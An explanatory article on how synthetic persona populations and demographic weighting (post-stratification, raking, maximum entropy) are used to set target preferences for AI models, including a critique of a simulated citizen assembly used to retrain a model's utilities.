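# Demographic weighting and the choice of population for synthetic publics that set AI values

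## What are synthetic populations for, and where do weights enter?

A synthetic population is a set of fictitious people that a researcher builds to represent a real population. Each member is a persona, a short profile that might give an age, an occupation and a state of residence. The researcher gives the profile to a language model, which answers questions as that person. The researcher then counts the personas' answers to estimate how the real population would have answered. These counts were first used as a cheap substitute for opinion surveys, and more recently to train models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had personas from US census records vote on pairs of outcomes, then trained a model to choose in the same proportions.

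### Why a developer might want a population, and why it might simulate one

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer usually steers it with human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring function to their picks and then trains the model to give answers that score highly. When raters disagree, fitting one scoring function to all their picks means settling the disagreement somehow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses the procedure as a kind of voting, with a rule that the developer may never have chosen deliberately.

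The rater pool is the electorate in that vote. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, point out that rater pools are typically convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, and over-represent some demographic groups while under-representing others. People outside the pool have influence only to the extent that raters share their views. How much this matters depends on how widely people differ. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who studied representative samples totaling 15,000 people from five countries and found that human preferences varied substantially more than the answers of various language models.

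A developer can name a population first and then look for its preferences. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI argued that no one should decide alone how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank candidate answers to contentious prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI listed the small pool and the language requirement among the study's limitations.

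Surveys of real people also collect too few answers to cover many questions. Each participant in OpenAI's survey judged between 5 and 20 prompts. In an earlier exercise by Huang and colleagues (2024), which Sana and colleagues describe, about 1,000 US adults cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules for an AI system. Mazeika and colleagues used 12,746 questions, each comparing two outcomes. That many votes would give each of these questions about three answers, far too few to tell a 55 per cent preference from a 70 per cent one. Personas can answer every question as many times as the developer will pay for, and can answer a new set next month. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, likewise give the cost and time of surveys as a reason to simulate them.

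The method comes from survey research, where Argyle, Busby and colleagues named it silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the backgrounds of thousands of real US survey respondents, one at a time, and compared its answers with the respondents' own. Researchers still dispute whether simulated answers are accurate enough. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 diverge meaningfully from human ones.

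### From votes to a utility

A preference is a comparison of two outcomes, x and y, in which a person prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent. If a person's preferences cover every pair of outcomes and never run in a circle (x over y, y over z, z over x), a utility function U can represent them. It gives each outcome a number, such that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. At this stage, only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

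Because the members of a population disagree, the population has no single preference of this kind, only a share of members who prefer the first of any two outcomes. Halpern and colleagues define this share as the probability that a person drawn at random from the target population prefers one option to the other.

A researcher can measure that share with a forced choice, in which the respondent sees two outcomes and must reply "A" or "B". The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used include a national carbon tax in the United States and a 2% rise in interest rates by the Federal Reserve. If 100 personas face this pair and 68 choose the carbon tax, the probability of choosing it is 0.68.

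The step from this probability to a utility uses a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On each occasion the respondent picks the outcome whose utility happens to come out higher. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference is also normal, and

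P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is the difference in mean utility, and the denominator is the combined spread. Since Φ(0.47) is about 0.68, the vote in the example puts the carbon tax 0.47 combined spreads above the rate rise. An even split would give a difference of zero, and a vote of 84 to 16 would give about one combined spread. A unanimous vote gives no finite difference, so an outcome that wins or loses every vote has no finite score until the researcher adds a constraint.

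Votes on one pair determine only the ratio of the difference to the spread. To score each outcome, the researcher collects votes on many pairs and looks for the means and standard deviations that best fit them all. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every mean leaves every probability unchanged. The choice of curve also affects the scores. Much of RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces Φ with the logistic function, and on that scale the same 68 votes correspond to a difference of 0.75.

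The target utility is the set of scores that a model is trained to match, or the choice probabilities from which the researcher fits those scores. When the choices come from a population, the spread in Thurstone's model mostly represents disagreement between people, and the utility difference measures how lopsided the vote was. It doesn't directly measure how much anyone cared. If the 68 mildly preferred the carbon tax and the other 32 dreaded it, the utility difference would still be 0.47.

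### The chain of decisions

Getting from a real population to a trained model takes seven decisions, which cover the constituency, the sampling frame, the draw of personas, the simulated answers, the weights, the target and the training.

The constituency is the set of beings whose preferences the developer means to count. Choosing it determines what a correct answer would be. Even an accurate poll of Canadians is the wrong poll if the constituency is everyone who uses the model.

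The sampling frame is the list or dataset from which the developer draws. It determines who can appear in the synthetic population and which facts the profiles can contain. Official statisticians distinguish the frame from the target population because a frame can omit people who belong in it or include people who do not. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines coverage errors as the resulting discrepancies between statistics for the target population and those for the population in the frame.

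If the constituency is all residents of the United States, a developer cannot draw a sample from the Census Bureau's full records, because the law requires the Bureau to keep personal information confidential. The developer can instead use the public microdata file of the American Community Survey, a large government survey, as its frame. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021), the one-year file holds individual records for about 1 per cent of the population, without names and with roughly 250 variables for each person. If the developer turns 1,000 rows of the file into profiles, one per row, those rows are the sample.

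Each record in the file stands on average for about a hundred people, so a resident who is missing from the file may still be represented by someone else's record. Someone who moved to the country after the survey year is not represented in this way. The file also includes records of 14-year-olds, whom a developer must remove if its constituency is adults only.

The frame can differ from the constituency even when a panel is carefully matched on other traits. Sana and colleagues chose US adults as their target population and assembled a panel of 145 raters that approximated US figures on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. Their frame was an international pool of raters, and only 56 of the 145 were in the United States. They describe this as a practical compromise to keep the pool large enough.

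The draw determines how many of each kind of person the synthetic population contains. The microdata file is a weighted sample, and the U.S. Census Bureau instructs users to apply its weights in any estimate meant to represent the population. A developer who draws every row with equal probability therefore reproduces the make-up of the file, which may differ from that of the country. The developer can instead draw rows in proportion to their weights, or draw them with equal probability and apply the weights in the count. Sun and colleagues used group-level figures instead of individual records, drawing each of eight attributes separately from its overall distribution in the group. This method loses the links between attributes, so a persona may combine a party and an ideology that seldom go together.

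Next, the developer simulates the answers, choosing which language model answers as the personas, how the prompt describes them, how the question is worded, and the order of the options. These choices determine how each kind of persona votes, and later weighting does not change any persona's answer.

A weight is a number that sets how much a persona's answer counts in the total. Developers usually derive weights from cells, where a cell is one combination of demographic categories, such as women aged 30 to 39 in Seoul. If w_g is the population share of group g and p_g is the rate at which personas in that group choose an option, the estimate for the whole population is the weighted average

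p = Σ w_g p_g

with shares that add up to 1. Suppose that 60 of the 100 personas in the carbon-tax example are under 50 and that 48 of them chose the tax, a rate of 0.8. Of the 40 older personas, 20 chose it, a rate of 0.5. The plain count of 68 per cent is already a weighted average, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 that the draw happened to supply. If people under 50 make up only 45 per cent of the constituency, the estimate becomes 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.635, and the utility difference falls from 0.47 to about 0.35. For a single persona this means a weight of 0.75 if it is under 50 and 1.375 if it is older.

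Argyle and colleagues write the same calculation in terms of probability. A language model has an implicit mix of backgrounds that comes from its internet training text and doesn't match any electorate. They replace that mix with backgrounds from a nationally representative survey and use the model only to estimate how people with each background vote. According to them, this correction works as long as those estimates are accurate.

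The target decision determines what the developer keeps from the weighted answers. The developer can keep the probability of 0.635, fit utilities to many such probabilities, or record only that the carbon tax won. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments record only the winner and treat the size of the majority as noise. In the example, the weights would then have no effect, because the carbon tax wins at both 68 and 63.5 per cent. Under a majority target, weights matter only for pairs where they change the winner.

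Training fixes how closely the model follows the target, and weights can enter here as well. Let q be the probability with which the model in training picks the carbon tax. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log q for each persona that voted for the tax and −log(1 − q) for each that voted against. With persona weights that sum to 1, the total penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

where p is the weighted share of votes for the tax. This is also the penalty for a single target of p, and it is smallest when q equals p. A developer who weights the votes before training and one who weights each persona's penalty during training are therefore solving the same problem.

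Sana and colleagues prove a related result for real raters. One of their schemes trains only on a panel of 145 people, drawn by a lottery that respects demographic quotas. The other keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by their chance of being drawn. The two training objectives are identical when averaged over the possible panels, but the trained models performed differently. When GPT-5.2 judged how well answers followed publicly chosen principles, the largest model from the panel scheme beat one trained on the unweighted pool in 61.8 per cent of comparisons, against 52.0 per cent for the weighting scheme. The panel scheme was trained on only one drawn panel, so part of the gap may be due to which 145 raters the lottery picked.

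## How was a simulated assembly used to rewrite a model's utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues made all of these decisions for one small model, after measuring the utilities that language models already have. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time and fitted Thurstone's model to the choices. The more capable the language model, the better a single set of scores predicted its choices.

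Some of the scores were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The researchers calculated this by asking about outcomes in varying quantities, such as the lives of N people in a given country, and working out which quantities of two things a model valued equally. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation where Mazeika was based, has since used this method to build a public dashboard covering newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the models in the original study also had very similar preferences across 150 US policy proposals, which the researchers linked to earlier reports of left-leaning bias.

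Mazeika and colleagues proposed changing a model's values to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who discuss a contested issue before making recommendations. They argued that assemblies produce balanced and ethically informed consensus, and they simulated one with a language model.

### Drawing the citizens and collecting their votes

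The profiles came from the one-year microdata file of the 2023 American Community Survey. Each listed a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, annual household income, marital status and state of residence. The survey doesn't ask about party affiliation, so the researchers assigned each profile Democrat or Republican with equal probability. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, then answered as each citizen.

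No fixed group of citizens sat through the whole exercise. For every question the researchers drew K profiles, with K = 6, and recorded the share of votes for the first outcome:

p̂ = (votes for the first outcome) / K

The 12,746 questions therefore required 76,476 votes. Each question compared two outcomes from a list of 373, which can form 69,378 pairs, so the assembly voted on at most about 18 per cent of them.

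The method draws the simulated citizens and then collects their votes, with no discussion in between. In *Artificial Utopia*, a research agenda for testing democratic institutions by simulation, Oswald (2025) divides an assembly's work into selecting the citizens, choosing and presenting the issues, and reaching a decision. Mazeika and colleagues simulated the selection but replaced the collective decision with separate votes. Their method is closer to an opinion poll, so the argument that assemblies reach a considered consensus doesn't apply to it.

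### Training on vote shares

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,196 questions and kept another 2,550 for testing. They used the assembly's vote shares directly as the target, without first fitting a utility to the votes. Training minimised the sum of two penalties.

One was the cross-entropy penalty from the previous section, with p̂ as the target, averaged over the training questions. Machine-learning researchers call p̂ a soft label because it can take values between 0 and 1. If four of the six citizens choose the carbon tax, the soft label is 0.67, while a hard label would be 1.

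The other penalty was there to preserve the model's general abilities. It used a separate collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, with those of the original model:

L_LM = average of Σ_l ‖h_l − h_l⁰‖²

Here h_l is the hidden state at layer l of the model in training, h_l⁰ is the original model's hidden state for the same text, and the bars denote the distance between them. The researchers also froze the final part of the network, which turns hidden states into words, and made two passes through the training questions.

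Outcomes that mention "you" are a problem because the word refers to the fictitious citizen when a persona reads them and to the model when it reads them in training. The examples that Mazeika and colleagues published include "You receive $500,000" and "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google". If the 373 outcomes include sentences like these, the model learned to prefer for itself what simulated citizens prefer for themselves. A developer might want an AI system to share citizens' views on a carbon tax but not their interest in money or promotion.

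### What the results measure

The small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards.

Both figures compare the model with simulated citizens. No human panel answered the questions, so the gain shows that an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate personas played by a 70-billion-parameter one. Mazeika and colleagues report no comparison run that trained the small model on the larger model's own preferences, without profiles. Such a run would separate the effect of the census data from the effect of copying a larger model.

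Accuracy also does not measure whether the model learned how divided the assembly was, although the training target includes that information. If the carbon tax had won the vote, a model that chose it with probability 0.99 would score as well as one that chose it with probability 0.67.

The training and test questions may also overlap. Mazeika and colleagues give a default of 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their study, which comes to 6,373 pairs for 373 outcomes. They normally ask about each pair in both orders, so the 12,746 questions may be 6,373 pairs asked twice. If the random split put one order of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the model was trained on the reverse of a test question. The published counts fit a split by whole pairs equally well, and that would have prevented this overlap.

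To assess political bias, the researchers compared the model's utilities on the 150 policy proposals with those of other models and of US politicians. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which sets of scores differ most, and plotted the models and politicians on the two main directions. The first accounted for 74.0 per cent of the variation and separated left from right. After training, the small model had moved away from the cluster of other models. The researchers describe its bias as visibly reduced but do not quantify the reduction.

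Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had also simulated the politicians on that plot, so one model supplied both the training target and the reference points for judging the result. The party draw could also account for much of the shift towards the centre, because an electorate that is half Democrat and half Republican will tend to land between the two parties, whatever the ages, occupations and home states of its members.

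Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the model's utilities still predicted its choices in free-form answers after training. They asked questions such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it named the option to which it gave the highest utility. In this small model, the rate fell by nearly a fifth, from 36.6 per cent before training to 30.0 per cent afterwards, though they call it mostly preserved.

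### Does the assembly represent the United States?

Mazeika and colleagues say that using real census profiles ensures that the assembly is "demographically representative of the broader U.S. population". For the seven survey attributes, this depends on whether they applied the file's weights, which they don't mention. They also don't mention an age limit, and without one some of the citizens would be children.

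Taking seven attributes together from one record has the advantage of keeping the links between them, so the assembly contains about the same proportion of young widows or highly paid farm workers as the file does.

Party has no such link to the rest of the profile. As described, a retired rancher in Wyoming and a student in Manhattan each have an even chance of being assigned to either main party. The draw also excludes independents and supporters of smaller parties, and it fixes the two main parties at equal size, which affects the target on any question where their supporters disagree.

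Ignoring the link can shift the result even when the national party shares are right. Imagine a country of two equally large states. Democrats make up 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second, so the country as a whole is evenly split. Democrats choose the carbon tax 90 per cent of the time in both states, while Republicans choose it 50 per cent of the time in the first and 10 per cent in the second. Real support is then

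- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 in the first state
- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 in the second

and 0.54 overall. If a coin toss assigns the parties, support becomes 0.70 in the first state and 0.50 in the second, or 0.60 overall. The toss has put half of the Republicans in the first state, where only a fifth of them really live and where Republicans like the tax more. If the gap between the parties were the same in both states, the two methods would agree. The size of this error therefore depends on how much partisans of the same party differ from place to place, or from one ethnic or age group to another.

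Argyle and colleagues avoided the problem by copying each complete background from one real survey respondent. A developer who prefers census records could use a political survey to estimate how likely each kind of person is to support each party, then assign each person a party at random using those probabilities.

The prompt treats the two parties differently. The model must answer with the biases and beliefs that fit the citizen's profile, but it must not assume that a Democrat holds far-left views or that a Republican holds moderate ones. The assembly can therefore include moderate Democrats but should contain no moderate Republicans. Both instructions push answers further right than the model would otherwise have put them.

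Mazeika and colleagues give no reason for this wording. They may have meant it as a rough correction after finding that the model played both parties too far to the left. They report no comparison with real Democrats and Republicans, so readers can't tell whether any such correction was too small or too large, and matching demographic attributes wouldn't show this either.

In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues kept the claim that the assembly is representative. They added that the experiment is a proof of concept because language models stood in for human participants. They also acknowledged, without specifying them, that the assembly still has "certain demographic and cultural limitations".

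### How much noise do six voters add?

A share based on six votes can take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Its standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the share that a very large panel would give, is

√( p(1 − p) / 6 )

when the voters are independent draws. At an even split this is √(0.25 / 6), or about 0.20. Only 31 per cent of panels would then divide three to three, and the rest would show a majority that doesn't exist in the wider population of personas. To bring the standard error down to 0.05, the researchers would have needed 100 voters per question and nearly 1.3 million votes in all.

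Small panels also often miss whole groups. The chance that all six citizens belong to the same party is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32, so this would happen on about 400 of the 12,746 questions. A group with 14 per cent of the population has a 40 per cent chance (0.86⁶) of being absent from a panel, so it would have no vote on some 5,200 questions.

The standard error of 0.20 already includes this chance variation in who is drawn. A developer can remove part of the variation by fixing the composition of each panel. Suppose that Democrats choose an outcome 90 per cent of the time and Republicans 10 per cent. With three citizens from each party on every panel, the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.12 without enlarging the panel.

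Training averages out much of the remaining noise. The cross-entropy penalty is linear in p̂, so its average over many possible panels equals the penalty for the true share p. Panel errors in one direction on some questions offset errors in the other direction on others, as long as the model learns a general pattern and doesn't memorise each result.

Each outcome appears in about 55 training questions and so receives about 330 votes. Near an even split, an error of 0.20 in one vote share corresponds to an error of about 0.51 combined spreads in the utility difference. Averaging over 55 questions could reduce that to about 0.07 for the score of one outcome. A prediction for two such outcomes would then be off by about 0.04 in probability, compared with 0.20 for a single panel. This best case assumes that one score per outcome describes the assembly well, that the scores of the competing outcomes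 are already known, and that every comparison is close. The real errors would be larger because lopsided votes give less information about the size of a difference.

Each of the 2,550 test labels comes from a single panel, so the labels aren't averaged in this way. If the personas favour an outcome by 60 to 40, that outcome wins a six-vote panel 54 per cent of the time, loses 18 per cent and ties 28 per cent. The researchers don't explain how they scored ties. With ties left out, a model that always chose the personas' favourite would match the panel on 75 per cent of such questions, and on 91 per cent of those with a 70 to 30 split.

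On that basis, the trained model could reach 90.6 per cent accuracy only if most test questions were more lopsided than 60 to 40. That is plausible, since the published examples range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any electorate would agree on which of those is better. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the model's accuracy on contested questions, which were the reason for consulting an assembly.

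More questions or larger panels would not reduce the errors that all the panels share. Every panel was drawn evenly by party and had the same instructions about Democrats and Republicans, so extra votes would only give a more precise estimate of what this electorate prefers.

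## How are simulated citizens made to match a census?

A developer can match a synthetic population to a census while drawing the personas, or afterwards by weighting their answers. The available methods depend on what the statistical office publishes. Some offices release microdata, such as the American Community Survey file. Others release a joint table, which gives a count for every combination of categories. Often the developer has only separate totals for each variable, such as the number of women, the number of people in their thirties and the number of residents of Seoul. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) make the same distinction between joint and separate totals in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, when they explain how pollsters correct online samples.

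### Drawing whole records

With microdata, the developer first removes the records of people outside the constituency. To draw a persona, the developer adds up the file's weights row by row, picks a random number between zero and the total, and takes the row where the running sum passes that number. A row with a weight of 150 is three times as likely to be drawn as a row with a weight of 50. The developer repeats this until the panel is full and turns each drawn row into a profile.

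A panel drawn in this way needs no further weights, and it keeps the links between attributes, even those that no published table covers.

Chance still affects the composition. If 40 per cent of a country's adults are young, the share of young people in a draw of 100 personas has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so a panel with 35 or 45 young personas would not be unusual. With 1,000 personas, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

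The method also fails when the file lacks an attribute the developer needs. For example, the American Community Survey does not record party affiliation. Many countries have no usable file. Pachet and Zucker (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Relaxation of Multi-Way Cardinality Constraints for Synthetic Population Generation*, note that individual records may be unavailable, legally restricted or too expensive to collect.

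### Filling quotas

A quota fixes the number of personas in a category or cell before the draw. With a joint table, the developer multiplies each cell's population share by the panel size, rounds the result, and draws that many personas from the cell. If microdata are also available, the developer can draw whole records within each cell. The quotas determine the panel's composition on the chosen variables, and the records supply the rest of each profile.

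Rounding can exclude small demographic groups from a panel. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, divided one million Korean personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and the smallest cell held 246 personas. A panel of 1,000 with the same proportions would need about a quarter of a persona from that cell, which would round down to zero every time. The developer can instead include one persona from the cell with a probability of about one quarter, or merge the cell with a neighbouring one.

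Quotas on separate traits do not determine how those traits combine. Suppose a census reports that 40 per cent of the population is young and 60 per cent is urban. If a panel of 100 personas meets both quotas and x of them are young and urban, then 40 − x are young and rural, 60 − x are old and urban, and x are old and rural. Any x from 0 to 40 is possible, so the young personas could all be rural, all be urban, or be any mix of the two.

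Adding quotas for pairs and triples of attributes narrows this range, but makes it computationally hard to find a panel that meets them all. Pachet and Zucker tried an exact solver with a limit of two minutes per run. With 12 attributes and 315 target counts, the solver could prove that its panel was the best possible only for sizes up to 30 personas. With 24 attributes and 3,621 target counts, it could not do so even for 10 personas, and it found no valid panel for sizes of 200 or more.

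### Weighting each cell

Weights can correct a panel that already exists. Suppose a developer has 100 personas, of whom 40 are young and urban, 10 young and rural, 30 old and urban, and 20 old and rural. Half the personas are young and 70 live in cities, so neither total matches the country above. Suppose also that the census office has published the joint table of age and residence, which puts 20, 20, 40 and 20 per cent of adults in these four groups, in the same order.

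Post-stratification gives every persona in cell g the weight

w_g = (population share of g) / (sample share of g)

which comes to 0.5 for the young urban personas, 2 for the young rural, 1.33 for the old urban and 1 for the old rural. The weighted panel now matches the joint table exactly, and therefore both totals.

The formula fails if a population cell contains no personas, because there is no one to weight. Empty cells become common as the developer adds variables, since each variable multiplies the number of cells by its number of categories. Adding five income bands would turn the 204 Korean cells into 1,020, more than a panel of 1,000 could fill. Survey researchers can merge neighbouring cells or use multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which estimates answers for cells with few or no respondents partly from the answers in similar cells.

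### Raking

Raking needs only the separate totals for each variable. It corrects one variable at a time and then starts again. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed it in 1940 for the US Census Bureau. The Bureau needed to adjust a table of sample counts to totals available for the whole population, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Deming, W. Edwards*.

The developer can also weight the same 100 personas without the joint table. Half are young and the target is 40 per cent, so the developer multiplies both young cells by 0.8 and both old cells by 1.2. The panel now has 68 urban and 32 rural personas by weight. To reach the targets of 60 and 40, the developer multiplies the urban cells by 60/68, or about 0.88, and the rural cells by 40/32, or 1.25.

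| Cell | Panel as drawn | After correcting age | After correcting place | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 40 | 32 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Young, rural | 10 | 8 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Old, urban | 30 | 36 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Old, rural | 20 | 24 | 30.0 | 29.4 |

Correcting the weights for place has moved the age shares off target, and the young now make up 38.2 per cent. A second cycle brings them to 39.9 per cent, and further cycles remove the rest of the error. Fienberg's 1970 paper *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* gives a simple geometric proof that the procedure converges. Once the weights converge, a young urban persona has a weight of 0.74 and an old rural one 1.47.

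Of all the values of x that fit the two totals, raking has selected 29.4. The reason lies in the odds ratio, which measures how strongly age and place go together. In the original panel the odds of living in a city are 40 to 10 among the young and 30 to 20 among the old, or 4 and 1.5, and their ratio is

(40 × 20) / (10 × 30) = 2.67

Each step of raking multiplies one number above the line and one below it by the same factor, so the ratio never changes. The limit is the only table with the right totals and an odds ratio of 2.67:

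x² / ((40 − x)(60 − x)) = 2.67, which gives x ≈ 29.4

In the census table from the previous example, young people are less likely than old people to live in cities. Their odds of doing so are 1, compared with 2 for old people, an odds ratio of 0.5. The panel has the opposite pattern. Raking matches the panel's totals for age and city living to the census but preserves that pattern, so young city dwellers make up 29.4 per cent of the weighted panel, compared with 20 per cent of the country.

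The effect on a vote depends on how the cells answer. If p is the rate at which each cell chooses the carbon tax, the raked estimate exceeds the post-stratified one by

0.094 × (p(young urban) − p(young rural) − p(old urban) + p(old rural))

If 90 per cent of young urban personas choose the tax and 50 per cent of all other personas do, raking estimates support at 61.8 per cent and post-stratification at 58 per cent. The two methods agree if the gap in support between young and old is the same in cities as in the countryside. Arletti and colleagues list missed interactions, like this one between age and place, among the weaknesses of raking.

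Raking recovers the true joint table only when the panel has the same odds ratio as the country. This would happen if the draw over-represented young people by one factor and city dwellers by another, with no extra factor for young city dwellers. A developer without the joint table usually can't check this. *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins* (Little and Wu, 1991) compares raking with three alternatives, including maximum likelihood and least squares, when the target population differs from the one sampled. In general, these methods match the same totals but produce different joint tables.

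An empty cell is harder to notice under raking than under post-stratification. Raking multiplies each cell by a factor, and zero times any factor is zero, so a panel with no young rural personas will never acquire any. Raking would still match the totals of 40 per cent young and 60 per cent urban by settling on 40 young urban, 20 old urban and 40 old rural personas, and a developer who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong. With a target of 30 per cent urban, the same panel would have no solution, because all 40 young personas would have to be among the 30 urban ones. Raking would then alternate between two tables without settling.

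### The price of unequal weights

A panel with unequal weights gives less precise estimates than an equally weighted panel of the same size. If every persona's answer has the same variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² Σw² / (Σw)². A plain average of n answers has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

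n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The 100 raked personas have an effective sample size of 93. Post-stratification corrects the association between age and place, but it lowers the effective sample size to 81 because the young rural personas then have a weight of 2.

When a few weights become very large, survey researchers often trim them. They set a maximum, cut every larger weight down to it, and rescale the weights to restore the total. Haziza and Beaumont, in a review of weighting at national statistical offices, describe trimming as an optional last step to improve efficiency. Korean election-polling rules, which Song and Hong cite, limit weighting ratios in advance to between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region.

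Capping weights at 1.5 would reduce the weight of each young rural persona in the example by a quarter. The effective sample size would rise from 81 to 85, but young rural people would make up 15.8 per cent of the weighted panel, compared with 20 per cent in the census. Trimming reduces noise but makes the panel's composition less accurate. A developer who can create personas would do better to draw ten more young rural ones, which would reduce the weight of each from 2 to 1.1 and keep their weighted share at 20 per cent.

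### Building personas from published totals

A developer without microdata or an existing panel must build profiles from totals. The simplest way is random silicon sampling, which draws each attribute separately. Sun and colleagues used this method, taking the distributions of race, age, party, church attendance and other attributes from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. They generated 5,441 personas, one for each respondent, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, how each would vote.

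Over ten repetitions, between 56.6 and 58.0 per cent of the personas chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump, compared with 58.9 per cent of the survey's respondents. On ten other questions, the match varied widely by group and topic and was worst, on average, for Black respondents. The personas were compared with the survey's respondents rather than the electorate, about 51 per cent of which voted for Biden.

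Sun and colleagues also ran a version in which each persona copied all the attributes of one respondent, and 55.6 per cent of those personas chose Biden. The personas with separately drawn attributes came closer to the survey, but this is weak evidence for drawing attributes separately. Both versions had about the same share of each party, race and age group, so the difference of roughly 1.8 points comes either from losing the correlations between attributes or from chance. Losing those correlations may have offset part of the model's error on this question, and could add to the error on another.

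Drawing each persona's party and ideology separately can make mismatches between the two very common. Suppose that two parties are equal in size, that nine in ten Democrats are liberal, and that nine in ten Republicans are conservative. One person in ten then has an ideology that is unusual for their party. If the developer draws party and ideology separately, half of the personas will have such a mismatch. The language model must then answer as thousands of people of an uncommon kind, and few real people's answers are available to check its answers against.

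Song and Hong measured the error caused by treating demographic attributes as unrelated. They multiplied the official Korean shares for sex, age group and province, then compared the product with the official joint table. Every separate total was exact, but the total variation distance was 5.2 percentage points, meaning the combined share of some group of cells was wrong by that much. Sex, age and province are only loosely related. Drawing each attribute separately would cause more distortion for attributes such as age, education and income, which are more closely linked.

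Maximum-entropy synthesis lets the developer add whatever joint information exists. The developer lists the published shares, such as 52 per cent women or 4 per cent women aged 35 to 44 in the Paris region, and looks for a probability p(x) for every possible profile x that reproduces them all. Many distributions do. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is the most evenly spread and so adds no association that the published shares don't require. It always has the form

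p(x) = exp( Σ λ_j f_j(x) ) / Z

where f_j(x) is 1 if profile x belongs to the j-th published group and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An algorithm starts with every λ at zero, raises the λ of groups that are too rare, lowers the λ of groups that are too common, and repeats until the shares match. The developer then draws as many personas as needed, all with equal weight.

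If the published shares cover only single attributes, maximum entropy gives the same result as drawing each attribute separately. In the example of age and place, x would be 24. Raking from an evenly filled table also gives this result. Maximum entropy therefore improves on separate draws only by using the tables for pairs and triples of attributes.

Pachet and Zucker compared maximum entropy with raking, using attributes from a 2024 US opinion survey with 5,626 respondents. With 12 attributes, tables for pairs of attributes and a panel of 1,000, raking missed the targets by 3.0 per cent on average and maximum entropy by 3.6 per cent. With 40 attributes, tables for triples and a panel of 5,626, raking missed by 35.2 per cent on average and maximum entropy by 9.5 per cent. Maximum entropy did better in every test with 28 or more attributes. They suggest that when many targets overlap, each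 correction in raking partly undoes earlier ones.

Raking can also match every total and still leave very few useful personas. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, Degli Esposti (2026) tested raking and maximum entropy on an artificial Italian population with 15 attributes and 31 tables of totals. Raking began with 100,000 profiles and ended with an effective sample size of 1,152, about 1.2 per cent. It could only reweight the profiles it started with, so combinations missing from that set stayed missing. Maximum entropy produced 97,025 distinct profiles with equal weights. In further tests of raking, the effective sample size fell from 7.1 per cent of the profiles with 12 attributes to 0.12 per cent with 40.

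These figures come from an unfavourable initial sample. Degli Esposti gave every value of every attribute the same chance of being drawn, so most profiles described unlikely people, and raking had to reduce their weights to almost zero. Raking shrinks the effective sample size much less when the file already resembles the population. When Song and Hong raked their million Korean personas to three official totals, the weights stayed between 0.91 and 1.09 and the effective sample size fell by less than 0.2 per cent.

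An effective sample of 1,152 is also enough for many purposes, since it gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points on a national vote share. The loss matters more for small groups, which may be left with one or two heavily weighted profiles. It also matters more for cost, since the developer would pay for 100,000 simulated answers and get the precision of 1,152. Drawing a new panel in proportion to the raked weights wouldn't recover the lost precision. The new weights would all be equal, so calculating the loss with Kish's formula would give zero, but the panel would consist largely of copies of the same profiles.

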